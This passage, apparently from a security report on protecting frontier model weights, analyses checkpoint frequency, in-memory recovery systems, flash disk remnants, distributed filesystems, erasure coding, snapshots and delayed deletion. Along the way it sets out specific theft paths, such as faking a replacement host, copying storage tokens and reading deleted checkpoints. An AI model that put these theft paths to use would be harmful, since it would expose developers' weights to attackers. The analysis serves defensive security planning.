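Waste rises slowly near the formula's optimal interval. If the operator doubles the interval to 27 minutes, the number of saves halves and the waste rises by a quarter, from 7.3 to 9.2 percent. The extra waste is 1.8 percent of the cluster, or the work of about 300 GPUs.

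Operators accept such losses in practice. During most of Solar Open's training, Lablup measured an interval of 133 minutes, while the formula gave 45. The estimated waste was 2.2 percent, against a minimum of about 1.3. Later in the run, the team shortened the interval to 81 minutes, which cut the waste to 1.82 percent, within 0.1 points of the minimum for that period. Real failures are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Lablup notes that operators often stopped a run just after a save, which lost little work, whereas unexpected failures could destroy two or three hours of it. Even so, the average loss over 23 interrupted runs was 0.98 hours, close to half the usual interval.

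With background saving, only the stall counts as δ, because the GPUs keep working during the upload. A failure during the upload still sends the run back to the previous checkpoint, but the added loss doesn't depend on T. If the worked run matched ByteCheckpoint's 0.59-second stall and 51-second save, the formula would give an interval of 115 seconds between saves. Over 54 days, that would mean about 40,600 saves totaling 327 PB, at an average of 70 GB per second.

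Faster saving gives engineers a reason to write many more copies. Wan and colleagues count the more frequent saves as a benefit, since a run can resume from a more recent point. In the worked run, a save every two minutes would waste about 1.5 percent of the cluster's time, and a save every 14 minutes about 4.2 percent. The difference equals the work of some 440 GPUs, and few companies would give that up without a stated security reason.

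A restart normally uses only the newest valid checkpoint, so older ones need not all be kept, but they tend to pile up. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 TB during the 55 days, enough for almost 400 of its checkpoints, and Lablup names accumulated checkpoint files as the main cause.

### Failure rates since Llama 3

The assumed 3.1 hours between interruptions come from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. That hardware is now several years old, and some newer figures are higher and others lower.

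Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3's rate was 3.8 if all 2,048 servers ran throughout. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in both cases. Faulty GPU computation had been the most common problem for Llama 3, but it fell to fourth after Meta learned to isolate misbehaving GPUs, and errors in the GPUs' memory became the most common. *Nemotron-H* (2025), an NVIDIA report on a model the company trained on 6,144 GPUs, credits a similar practice, implemented in NVIDIA's own monitoring service, with making the gaps between failures 3.3 times as long. By the formula, that would lengthen the best interval between checkpoints by a factor of 1.8.

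Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, a figure they describe once as an estimate and once as production data. Scaling up Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs in proportion to the number of servers would give only one every 50 minutes at 100,000. Lablup's small cluster also had a high rate of interruptions for its size, with one abnormal end every 56 hours on 60 hosts. That count includes stops by operators, and the GPUs were a new model with software problems.

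The table scales each rate to the worked run's 2,048 hosts, assuming for simplicity that failures grow in proportion to the number of hosts.

| Source of the rate | Time between failures, worked run | Best interval with a 30 s stall | Saves in 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 5.1 hours | 17 minutes | 4,400 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 5,700 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 7,400 |
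| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes | 7,800 |

The rates differ by a factor of three, but the interval depends on their square root, so it ranges only from 10 to 17 minutes. The worked run's figure is a reasonable middle value.

Failure counts are comparable only if they include the same kinds of failure. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, a ByteDance system detected about 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about one every three minutes. Training still made progress 97 percent of the time, so most of these failures can't have stopped a whole run.

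The formula also assumes that every failure forces the entire run to reload from storage, which Salpekar and colleagues designed a system to avoid. At 100,000 GPUs, a full restart took up to 10 minutes out of every 18, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. Their system divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete training state. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and that replica later fetches the current state from a healthy replica's host memory. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, the stall per failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, which raises the share of useful time to 80 percent.

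The copy in permanent storage is then needed only to restart the whole system. In Meta's design, one replica writes it every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step, even though a GPU or server fails about every 18 minutes. At that interval, the run in the worked example would save about 2,300 times instead of 5,700 and write 19 PB instead of 46 PB.

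## Recovery copies in host memory and on local disks

Most failures in a large run hit a single host, and all the other hosts still hold their parts of the training state when it happens. A copy inside the cluster therefore gets the run going again sooner than one in remote storage, meaning shared storage outside the training hosts. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, add up the time that one failure wastes:

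wasted time = S + T/2 + L

A failure wastes S + T/2 + L on average, where S is the time a full save takes, T is the interval between saves, and L is the time needed to load the checkpoint again. S is included because the GPUs keep training during the upload, so a checkpoint is already S old when it becomes usable. Wang and colleagues give the example of MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes 42 minutes to save over a storage link of 20 gigabits per second. L is also 42 minutes, and so is T if each save starts as soon as the last one ends. The average failure then wastes 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes.

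### Which failures each copy survives

| Failure | Copy in the host's own memory | Copy on the host's own disk | Copy in another host's memory | Copy in remote storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process crashes | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Host restarts | Lost | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Host leaves the cluster for repair | Lost | Out of reach | Survives | Survives |
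| Rack loses power | Lost | Readable when power returns | Survives only in a different rack | Survives |
| Whole cluster loses power | Lost | Readable when power returns | Lost | Survives |

The copy in a host's memory survives a crash only if it is stored outside the training process, for example in shared memory or in a separate program. For Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 7 percent of interruptions to software bugs and another 11 percent to kernel faults and system reboots, which wipe a host's memory but leave its disks intact. Most of the others were hardware faults, which require a replacement host. Even then, the 2,047 healthy hosts in the worked example could reload their shards from their own memory, and only the replacement would need a copy from elsewhere.

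### GEMINI and the placement of copies

Wang and colleagues at Rice University and Amazon implemented the idea in a system called GEMINI, which is unrelated to Google's models of the same name. GEMINI divides the hosts into groups, usually pairs. Each host keeps a copy of its own shard in ordinary memory and sends another copy to its partner.

Pairing hosts so that each stores the other's copy is safer than a ring, in which every host sends its copy to the next. Two of four hosts can fail together in six ways. Two of the six destroy both copies of a shard if the hosts are paired, compared with four in a ring. With 16 hosts in pairs, a complete set remains in memory after two simultaneous failures 93.3 percent of the time. In the worked run, the chance that two failed hosts were partners would be one in 2,047. That calculation assumes that hosts fail independently, so it doesn't cover a power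 cut that takes out a whole rack.

The copies travel over the same network as the training traffic. GEMINI times about the first 20 steps to find when the network is idle, then sends the shard in small pieces at those times. Each piece goes from one GPU to a GPU on the partner host, then into the partner's host memory. The weights therefore cross the GPU network in readable form and are stored on a host that does not need them for its own work.

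An agent on every host reports the host's health to a small shared database, and one of them, the root agent, watches the reports. If only the software crashed, every host reloads its own copy. If a host broke, the root agent asks the cloud provider for a replacement, which takes over the old host's position and fetches the missing shard from its partner. If both partners are gone, every host must go back to the last checkpoint in remote storage, because the surviving memory copies come from a later step and can't be combined with that checkpoint.

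Wang and colleagues tested GEMINI on 128 GPUs in 16 hosts with a model of 100 billion parameters. A training step took 62 seconds and copying the state took less than three seconds, so GEMINI could make a copy at every step without slowing the training. By the formula above, a failure wasted about a minute and a half, less than a thirteenth of the time wasted when the run saved to remote storage as often as the link allowed.

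That factor of 13 covers only lost work and loading. The whole recovery took about 7 minutes after a software failure and 12 after a hardware failure. The agents spent 162 seconds turning the memory copies into files that PyTorch could load, the training software needed more than four minutes to warm up, and a new host took four to seven minutes to arrive. The comparison also used slow remote storage, at 2.5 GB per second. Wang and colleagues calculate that storage would need 800 GB per second to match GEMINI on 16 hosts. At the 250 GB per second rated maximum of Lablup's cluster, GEMINI would copy about three times as fast as storage, rather than several hundred times. But GEMINI's speed grows with the number of hosts. In the worked run, each host would send 3.9 GB to its partner, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 400 gigabits per second.

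Independent evidence on GEMINI is mixed. sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, which records the conference's review of the code, lists the results as reproduced. But *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023), which proposes a rival system, REFT, reports tests of earlier methods of this kind on 8 to 32 GPUs in which copying between hosts took up to 6.63 times as long as a training step. Both results could be right, since GEMINI's 62-second steps left the network idle for long stretches. An operator with shorter steps would have to copy less often.

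### TierCheck: full copies and small updates

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic by saving the full training state only every 50 steps. Between these base checkpoints, it saves differential checkpoints containing the compressed gradients of each step. It keeps only the largest 1 percent of gradient values for large arrays and rounds the values for small arrays to eight bits.

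Both kinds of checkpoint go into the host's own memory and a neighbouring host's memory, and a background program then uploads them to remote storage. The neighbour is in the same rack because the link between them is fast and rack failures are rare. If a rack does fail, training can recover from the remote copy.

After a failure, the processes agree on the newest base checkpoint that all of them can reach. Each process loads its shard from the nearest surviving copy, then applies the saved gradients in order using Adam's update rule. On a model with 20 billion parameters, re-applying the gradients from 100 steps took 16.6 seconds, while repeating those training steps took 239 seconds. Loading and re-applying together took about 9 seconds after a process crash, 18 after the loss of a host and 24 after a power cut to all four hosts. These times leave out the minutes needed to detect the failure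 and restart the software.

Han and colleagues report faster recovery than GEMINI in every case, but they tested their own rebuilt version of it, stating that GEMINI's code is not public. The conference reviewers list the code as available. The rebuilt version took 33 seconds to recover each time because it loaded from shared storage after every kind of failure, although Han and colleagues elsewhere credit GEMINI with recovery from local and neighbouring memory.

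The tests used 16 GPUs and models of up to 40 billion parameters, and saving at every step slowed training by 10.7 to 15.1 percent. That would slow the worked run more than ordinary saves every 14 minutes, which lose only 7.3 percent to stalls and repeated work. TierCheck can keep the slowdown within 3.5 percent by saving every five steps. Recovery is approximate because the saved gradients omit most of the values. Han and colleagues checked the effect on model quality only with a model of 124 million parameters, and their argument that larger models tolerate the approximation better remains untested.

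TierCheck's deletion rule helps security as well as saving space. A coordinating process waits until every host has stored its part of a new base checkpoint remotely, then signals all hosts to delete the older copies. With a 20-billion-parameter model, each cleanup reduced remote storage to a single 228 GiB checkpoint. A program without such a rule had accumulated 1,140 GiB after 100 steps.

### LayerCheck: saving only the layers that changed

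Layers learn at different speeds, so *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) skips saving those that have hardly changed. For each layer, the program adds up how much the weights have changed relative to their size. When a layer's total passes about 0.1 percent, the program saves that layer with its optimizer state and resets the total. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a failure, it loads the newest saved version of every layer, so the restored model mixes layers from different steps, and continues from the step at which the run stopped.

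Sun and colleagues report that LayerCheck's checkpoints are up to 22.6 times smaller in total than those of LowDiff, a system that saves compressed gradients at every step. For a model with seven billion parameters, LayerCheck wrote 1.2 TB over 1,692 steps, against 19.3 TB for LowDiff and 180 TB for a full save at every step. But training doesn't need a full save at every step. The 1.2 TB equals about 11 full checkpoints, so a program that saved everything once every 150 steps would write about the same amount. LayerCheck's advantages over that schedule are that it spreads the writing out and repeats no steps after a failure.

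The restored models' final loss was within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run's, and their test scores were about the same. All of these results come from fine-tuning three models of one to seven billion parameters on one server with eight GPUs. Fine-tuning changes weights slowly. During pretraining, when learning rates are usually much higher, more layers would cross the threshold and the savings would shrink. Sun and colleagues tested frequent failures on larger systems only in simulation.

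LayerCheck stores less data, but the stored model is just as complete. A thief could assemble the layers as the recovery program does and get a model that works about as well. The operator also can't just delete old files, since the newest copy of a slow layer may be in one of them.

*ZOCHECK* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a system for zeroth-order fine-tuning, which estimates each update from two test runs of the model instead of computing gradients. One random seed and a few numbers determine each update, so the program logs a few tens of bytes per step while the CPU repeats the updates on a copy of the model. The host's memory then holds two extra sets of weights. The log is sensitive too, because anyone who has the starting model and the log can rebuild the fine-tuned weights. If the starting model is public, a thief would need to steal only the log,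 which could be a few hundred kilobytes.

### Recovery from live replicas

A training run that keeps several complete copies of its state in use can recover from a failure without a saved checkpoint. For its first Gemini models, Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and recovered from an intact one after each unplanned hardware failure, according to the company's report, which HackerNoon's *Gemini* reprints. The share of time its largest job spent on useful training rose from 85 to 97 percent. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google adds that training now continues on fewer groups of chips after a local failure, but, as Salpekar and colleagues note, it gives no further details.

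Meta's replica system for 100,000 GPUs is better documented. A returning replica fetches the state from the end of the latest step, say step 99, over HTTP while the healthy replicas compute step 100. It contributes a zero gradient to step 100. Every replica applies the same total gradient to the same weights, so they all finish the step in the same state.

Smaller clusters have less need of the replica system, since Meta's 32,000-GPU job relied on ordinary checkpoints and still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on training. In Meta's only full-scale test of the system, which was brief, dropping the failed replica stalled training for about three minutes, and taking it back added 100 seconds. That is more than the reported three minutes per failure, which appears to assume two fixes that Meta had not yet retested at full scale. With the measured stalls, the calculated share of useful time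 would be about 72 percent instead of 80, still far better than with full restarts.

*CheckFree*, a method from the company Gensyn, uses no copies and instead replaces the lost weights of one pipeline stage with an approximation based on the neighbouring stages. Gensyn claims that this makes training up to 1.6 times as fast as with conventional checkpointing when failures are frequent. An operator would trade some of the model's accuracy for fewer copies.

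### What these copies mean for a thief

The table applies each method to the worked run, assuming 20 seconds per step, as in Meta's runs.

| Method | Sets of the saved state in host memory | Saves to remote storage in 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saving every 14 minutes | Up to 4 | 5,700 |
| GEMINI, with a remote save every 3 hours | 4 | 430 |
| TierCheck, with a base checkpoint every 50 steps | 2, briefly 4 | 4,700 |
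| Live replicas, with a remote save every 100 steps | About 1 during a recovery | 2,300 |

GEMINI's four sets are two finished copies and two in progress. It saves to remote storage every three hours, an interval that Wang and colleagues took from the training of the BLOOM model. This interval suits the worked run well. If we assume that an event wipes all memory copies once a month, the Young–Daly formula with a 30-second stall gives an interval of 3.5 hours.

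Reducing remote saves from 5,700 to 430 lowers the risk of theft more than the extra memory copies raise it. A thief can read checkpoints in remote storage with a single stolen credential, but would have to read memory on at least 1,024 hosts, one from each pair, to collect GEMINI's copies. A thief with that much access could already get the weights from GPU memory on 64 hosts. TierCheck as tested would reduce remote saves much less, though its deletion rule limits how many checkpoints remain.

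These systems enlarge the trusted computing base. GEMINI's health database never handles weights, but an attacker who controlled it could report a healthy host as dead and present their own machine as the replacement. The partner would then send that machine a readable shard. In Meta's design, a fake replica could receive the complete state at once, and HTTP alone provides neither encryption nor authentication. Hosts therefore need to verify a new machine's identity before sending it anything.

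Recovery copies also cannot replace every older checkpoint, because they contain only the latest state. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors on seven hosts, and finding the cause took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. A copy made after such an error or after deliberate tampering contains the corrupted values too, so the operator needs a few older checkpoints to return to.

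### Deleted data on flash disks

Copies in memory disappear when a host loses power, unless the operating system has written them to disk. Linux can move files in shared memory to swap space on a disk when memory runs short, and a crash dump can save parts of memory for later analysis. Operators can turn off both swap and crash dumps.

Copies on local disks last much longer, even after a program deletes them. Hosts usually have flash disks, which write data in small pages but can erase only large blocks of pages. When a program overwrites a file, the disk's controller writes the new data to fresh pages and marks the old ones as stale. Deleting a file also frees its pages without erasing them immediately. The controller erases blocks of stale pages later, when it needs the space. The disk also has spare capacity that the host can't address, so filling the disk with zeros may miss some of the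 old data.

Ordinary software can't read stale pages, but someone who removes the flash chips or controls the disk's firmware may be able to. An attacker with a state's resources could do this to a disk that leaves the building for repair or disposal. Broken disks are the hardest to erase. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put disks into read-only mode, so the host could no longer overwrite anything on them.

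Encryption solves this problem if it starts before the first write. The host encrypts each shard with a random 32-byte key and writes only the encrypted data to the disk. The key itself must never reach the flash disk, where it could leave remnants of its own. When the host destroys the key, all remnants of the shard become unreadable, including those on stale pages and broken disks. Many flash disks can also encrypt everything internally and replace their key on command, but the owner then has to trust the firmware to discard the old key, and a broken disk may not accept the command.

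An encryption key held only in the host's memory is lost when the host restarts, so the disk copy can't be read just when it would have had an advantage over a memory copy. To read it after a restart, the host has to get the key from another machine, which adds a key service to the trusted computing base. The worked run can avoid this by keeping no checkpoints on local disks. With remote saves every three hours, it would lose an average of 1.5 hours of work, or 0.2 percent of the run, if the whole cluster lost power once a month.

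## Distributed filesystems and object stores

Because the example run keeps no checkpoints on local disks, every copy that has to survive a power cut must be in remote storage. This is usually a distributed filesystem, which spreads files over many servers but appears to programs as one large disk. The alternative is an object store, which keeps each file under a name, without a tree of folders, and returns it in response to a web request with a valid credential.

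The main examples are Lustre, 3FS and Tectonic. Lustre is an open-source filesystem from supercomputing, and *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) lists users including xAI and NVIDIA. DeepSeek built 3FS, the Fire-Flyer File System, for its own AI clusters. Meta's Tectonic stores data for the whole company, from photos to AI models, and Wan and colleagues mention it as the checkpoint store for Llama 3.1. Commercial object stores are harder to examine, and their customers can't count the components that handle their checkpoints. Pan, Stavrinos and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook's Tectonic Filesystem*, could not compare their system with Amazon's because Amazon's design was not public.

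### From the training process to the disk

Once a shard has been written to files, the upload threads pass them to the storage client. Lustre's client runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system (Day and Simmons, 2025, *Lustre Upstreaming*), so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole host. The 3FS client runs as an ordinary program. It registers a region of shared memory with the network card so that storage servers can place data there directly, according to the personal blog mohakchugh.is-a.dev. Tectonic's client is a library inside the application, and Pan and colleagues note that any bug in it is also a bug in the application.

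The client then asks a metadata service, which records each file's name, size, owner and the location of its pieces, where to put the file. HDFS, an older filesystem that ByteDance uses for checkpoints, keeps these records on a single server, and Wan and colleagues warn that a burst of requests from a training cluster can overload it. The worked run would send 49,152 files at nearly the same time. Newer systems therefore spread the records over many machines. Lustre divides them among dedicated servers, 3FS keeps them in a database called FoundationDB, and Tectonic keeps them in one called ZippyDB (Modrzyk, 2025, *Scalable Metadata in Distributed File Systems*).

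The metadata service determines who may open which file, so it has indirect access to the weights even if it never handles them. An attacker who can write to its database could make their own account the owner of a checkpoint.

Next, the client cuts the shard into pieces and sends them to the storage servers, which save them in an ordinary local filesystem. An administrator on a storage server can read the pieces there without authorization from the metadata service. Caches add more readable copies. For example, each of Tectonic's storage servers has 36 hard disks and a flash disk that caches frequently read pieces.

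The system also has to store extra data so that the checkpoint survives a broken disk. In 3FS, the client sends a piece to one storage server, which passes it down a chain of servers, and the write finishes only when every server in the chain has stored it. In Tectonic, the client library creates the extra data and sends it to the servers directly. In one configuration, it turns a block into 15 pieces and asks 19 servers in different parts of the data centre to reserve space. It sends the pieces to the first 15 servers that accept and reports success once 14 have stored theirs.

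When a disk fails, background software rebuilds the missing pieces from the surviving ones. In 3FS, the preceding server in the chain sends whole pieces to the replacement. Tectonic runs a separate repair service that compares the contents of every disk with the metadata. This software needs permission to read any piece in the cluster, so its credentials are at least as useful to a thief as those of the training account. It also constantly reads large amounts of data, which would make a theft through it hard to notice.

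| Stage | Software that handles the readable shard | Who has administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Client, host's operating system | Cluster administrators, the scheduler's agent |
| Metadata service | None, but it records names, sizes and locations | Storage administrators |
| Storage servers | Server software, operating system, caches | Storage administrators |
| Redundancy | Client (Tectonic) or storage servers (3FS) | Whoever administers those machines |
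| Repair | Repair service or storage servers | Storage administrators |

The table covers the case where the training program sends its files unencrypted. Storage administrators are often a different team from the people who run the training cluster, so storing weights this way roughly doubles the kinds of staff who could read them.

### Lustre, 3FS and Tectonic compared

| | Lustre | 3FS | Tectonic |
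|---|---|---|---|
| Published size | Over 700 PB in use, hundreds of storage servers | 180 storage servers with 2,880 flash disks | 4,208 storage servers with 1,590 PB in one cluster |
| Redundancy | Disk arrays under each server, optional mirroring | Two full copies | Nine data pieces and six extra pieces for long-lived data |
| Published throughput | Tens of TB per second, reading and writing | 7.3 TB per second, reading | Terabytes per second |
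| Client authentication | Network address by default, keys or Kerberos as options | Token stored on the host | Separate token for each layer |

These throughput figures are hard to compare. Dilger, Lustre's principal architect, describes what the software can reach in very large installations rather than a particular test, whereas the 3FS figure comes from DeepSeek's production system. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its cluster, describes 180 servers, each with 16 flash disks and two 200-gigabit network cards. Their combined network capacity is 9 TB per second. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) reports that 3FS reached 6.6 TiB (7.3 TB) per second, about 80 percent of that capacity. Saving would be slower, since every byte has to reach two servers. Yang and Li say in their slides, *DeepSeek-AI Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)* (2025), that its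 write throughput may be much lower than that of other designs.

The worked run needs a much smaller system than any of these. Saving a checkpoint in the assumed 30 seconds requires about 270 GB per second, or 540 GB per second if the storage keeps two copies. Each of DeepSeek's servers can receive 50 GB per second, so 11 of them could just handle the higher rate, and two dozen would leave a comfortable margin. A store of that size, used only for checkpoints, would add far fewer machines to the trusted computing base than a shared one. On Tectonic, the checkpoints would share disks with data from hundreds of applications, including Facebook's news feed and advertising. Tectonic also depends on Meta's systems for configuration and software deployment, which therefore have indirect access to everything it stores.

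The systems also differ in how they authenticate clients. By default, Lustre accepts TCP connections only from privileged ports, according to *Introducing the Lustre File System*, a chapter of its manual. Only an administrator can open such a port, so the check works only if every administrator on a client machine is honest. NFS, the traditional Unix file-sharing protocol, has the same weakness. Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* states that the default method sends user IDs without authentication and that anyone with administrator rights on a client can easily defeat it.

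Lustre administrators can restrict access further by grouping clients into "nodemaps", each with its own rules. By default, a nodemap denies administrators on its clients administrator rights over the filesystem. Without this protection, an administrator on any client could read, change or delete every file, according to the Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*. But an administrator on a training host can still switch to the training account and read the checkpoints.

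Nodemaps usually identify clients by network address, which an attacker can fake. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, considers addresses trustworthy if users have no administrator rights on the clients, or if the site uses strong authentication. The first condition fails when an attacker has taken over a training host, so the worked run needs strong authentication. Lustre offers Kerberos, which proves identity with short-lived tickets, and secret keys shared between clients and servers. With shared keys, servers refuse a client that fakes its address, because its key doesn't match.

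Shared keys don't necessarily hide the weights from someone listening on the network. Several modes only authenticate clients or detect altered messages, and the Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption* lists only one mode, skpi, that also encrypts the data. The keys also depend on a security layer that is missing from the client developers are preparing for the standard Linux kernel. Simmons (2026), in *Upstream efforts progress*, reported in May that he was working to restore it. An operator who switched to that client before the layer was restored would lose the protection.

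In DeepSeek's setup guide for 3FS, an administrator creates a token, and the client reads it from a file on the host. An attacker who controls the host can copy the token. Meta's Tectonic uses finer-grained tokens. When a program opens a file, an authorization service issues a token that identifies the resource and is valid for the next layer of the system. Each layer then issues a token for the layer below it, and the storage server checks the token before returning data. The check takes tens of microseconds, so Meta can run it on every read. A stolen Tectonic token exposes only the resource it identifies, but an attacker who controls a training process can request new tokens.

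An attacker with write access could tamper with data or interrupt a save. Tectonic allows one writer per file, but the most recent process to open the file becomes its writer. An attacker with the training account's rights could therefore take over a file while the training program is saving it. Tectonic also compares checksums, short numbers computed from the data, whenever it moves or transforms a piece of data. Meta added these checks because memory errors are common across thousands of machines. They do not stop an attacker who changes the data and computes a new checksum.

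### Replication and erasure coding

Replication stores several full copies of the data, while an erasure code stores the data once and adds pieces calculated from it. In the simplest case, a system stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, on separate disks and their sum on a third. If the disk with *a* fails, the system recovers *a* by subtracting *b* from the sum. A 6+3 code cuts a block into six data pieces and calculates three parity pieces from them. Any six of the nine pieces are enough to rebuild the block.

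An *r*+*k* code stores (*r* + *k*)/*r* bytes for each byte of data. The worked run's 8.05 TB checkpoint needs 8.05 × 9/6 = 12.1 TB with a 6+3 code and 8.05 × 3 = 24.2 TB with three full copies.

| Scheme | Disk failures it survives | One checkpoint | All 5,700 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies (3FS) | 1 | 16.1 TB | 92 PB |
| Three copies | 2 | 24.2 TB | 138 PB |
| 8+2 code (Lustre 2.18) | 2 | 10.1 TB | 57 PB |
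| 6+3 code | 3 | 12.1 TB | 69 PB |
| 9+6 code (Tectonic) | 6 | 13.4 TB | 76 PB |

The last column applies only if nobody deletes a checkpoint during the 54 days. The code that survives six failures takes up little more than half the space of three full copies, so large operators use erasure codes for most long-lived data. Replication remains useful for small, frequent writes because the system can store them without first gathering a whole block.

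The operator can't save space by dropping redundancy and falling back on an older checkpoint after a disk failure, because the system spreads each checkpoint over most of its disks and one dead disk would probably damage every checkpoint. Farrell (2026) explains in *Lustre File Data Resiliency* that Lustre's new erasure coding adds parity only after a file has been idle for some time, usually minutes. A checkpoint therefore lacks this protection while the program is writing it, although the disk arrays beneath each server still cover single disk failures. Farrell's team plans to mirror checkpoints as clients write them and to add immediate erasure coding later. Until then, a separate tool has to reread the finished file to calculate the parity, which gives one more program direct access to the weights.

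Erasure coding also reduces how much of a checkpoint a thief can read from stolen disks. With three-way replication, each disk holds complete blocks, so a thief needs only one of the three disks that store a given block. With a 6+3 code, a disk holds at most a sixth of any block, or a parity piece that is useless without five other pieces. Suppose a thief gets a random tenth of all disks, for example from a careless disposal company. Under replication, the chance that the thief has none of a block's three disks is 0.9³, or 73 percent, so the thief could read about 27 percent of the checkpoint. With the 6+3 code, the thief could read only the data pieces on the stolen disks, about 10 percent of the checkpoint, because the chance of holding six of a block's nine pieces is below one in 10,000.

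The code does not keep the data secret, though, because six of the nine pieces are unchanged slices of the original. In Meta's test of Tectonic with 72 MB blocks, each piece was 8 MB, so a single data piece can hold two million consecutive 32-bit weights. Those weights would be of little use alone, since a disk in a cluster as large as Meta's would hold only about 11 pieces of the worked run's checkpoint.

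Neither scheme protects the weights from someone who can issue a valid read. The client fetches the pieces, rebuilds any that are missing and returns the complete file, just as it does for the training program. The 32-bit weights make up 2.7 TB of the checkpoint. One host with a 400-gigabit network connection could read them in under a minute, whether the system stores them on 20 disks or 150,000.

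### Snapshots, backups and delayed deletion

A snapshot preserves a filesystem as it was at a certain moment. It takes up almost no space at first because it shares the existing data, but it keeps the contents of files that are later deleted. If the operator of the worked run keeps only the two newest checkpoints while the storage team keeps daily snapshots for 30 days, the snapshots would preserve 60 checkpoints, or 483 TB before redundancy. None of them would appear in the normal file listing.

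Many Lustre systems can't yet make such snapshots. In the annual user survey that Jones (2026) presents in *Community Release Update*, 64 percent of sites stored their data only on ldiskfs, a local filesystem for which Lustre lacks snapshots, and another 30 percent used ZFS, which has them. The survey had just 47 respondents, so the shares are rough. Snapshots for ldiskfs were among the features that users missed most, which suggests that this source of copies will grow.

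Backups create copies on other machines, and the machines that make the backups need broad access. *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap*, another chapter of the Lustre manual, describes two settings that together give "backup nodes, transfer points, or other administrative mount points" unrestricted access to the filesystem. An attacker who takes over such a machine can read every checkpoint without touching the training cluster. Lustre systems can also move files automatically to cheaper storage, and Dilger's diagram includes tape and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the archive is in one of those clouds, a rule that archives all files older than a month would send any checkpoint left that long to another company.

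Replication between sites protects data against the loss of a whole data centre. Tectonic leaves this to the large systems built on top of it. Facebook's store for photos and videos keeps a second copy in another data centre and uses a 10+4 code at both sites, so it stores 2.8 bytes for each byte of data. The worked run would then need 22.5 TB per checkpoint, in two buildings with two sets of administrators. Clients far from the data connect through a proxy server, which also handles the data in readable form. The run gains little from this arrangement, since a disaster that destroys the storage would probably stop the training cluster too. To avoid losing months of work, the operator could send one checkpoint a week to a second site instead of 5,700 in 54 days.

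The next version of Lustre, planned for the last quarter of 2026, will let clients store copies of the files they read on their own flash disks. If a site used this cache for checkpoints, each restart would put shards back on the local disks from which the operator had just removed them, and the shards would be readable unless they were already encrypted. To prevent this, an administrator would have to exclude the checkpoint folders from the cache.

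Delayed deletion is the largest source of extra copies. Tectonic marks files as deleted and removes their contents later, so that deletion is fast. The next Lustre version will add a trash can, which keeps deleted files until they reach a certain age or the filesystem becomes too full. Dilger gives seven days and 80 percent full as example limits. Files in the trash no longer count toward the storage quota, so the training team may not notice them.

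With a save every 14 minutes, seven days of trash would hold about 740 checkpoints from the worked run, or nearly 6 PB. With a remote save every three hours, it would still hold 56. Users can list and recover their own deleted files, so an attacker with the training account's credential could read all of these checkpoints too.

The operator has some reason to keep deleted files. Dilger lists malicious deletion among the cases where the trash can helps, and an attacker who wanted to stop the run might well try to delete its checkpoints. A seven-day backlog guards against that but takes up a lot of storage. The operator could instead exclude the checkpoint folder from the trash can and copy one checkpoint a day to a place where the training account can add files but not delete them. Keeping each copy for a week would leave seven older copies instead of 740.

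### Published flaws and code size

Lustre's most serious recent flaw let users read files that should have been off limits to their user or group ID. *Lustre Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2024) rates it 9.1 out of 10 and lists versions 2.13, 2.14 and early releases of 2.15 as affected. On an affected system, any user with a job on the cluster might have been able to read the checkpoints. Developers released the corrected version in December 2023, and the public notice followed in March 2024. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk vulnerability in Lustre* (2024), a warning to European research computing centres, notes that sites could also disable user namespaces, a Linux feature that some sites need to run containers.

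Memory-handling errors are another common type. CIRCL's *ksmbd* (2025) records a flaw in a file server built into the Linux kernel, where the code that read a file's security settings could access memory outside the intended area. Such errors can crash a machine, and some expose its memory or let an attacker run code. Because the server is part of the kernel, an attacker who could run code through it would control the whole storage machine, regardless of its file permissions.

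A third flaw affected the Linux client for Ceph, another distributed filesystem. According to GCVE's *ceph* (2025), the client could trigger a kernel failure when it handled an encrypted file of a certain size. This flaw could cause a stoppage rather than theft. It shows that encryption in the client can remove servers from the trusted computing base but also introduce new faults on the training hosts.

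These flaws were no longer zero-days once fixes were released, but many sites update slowly. Jones reports that a significant number of Lustre servers still run Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, despite its limited support. For an attacker with a state's resources, unpublished flaws matter more, and their number probably grows with the amount of code.

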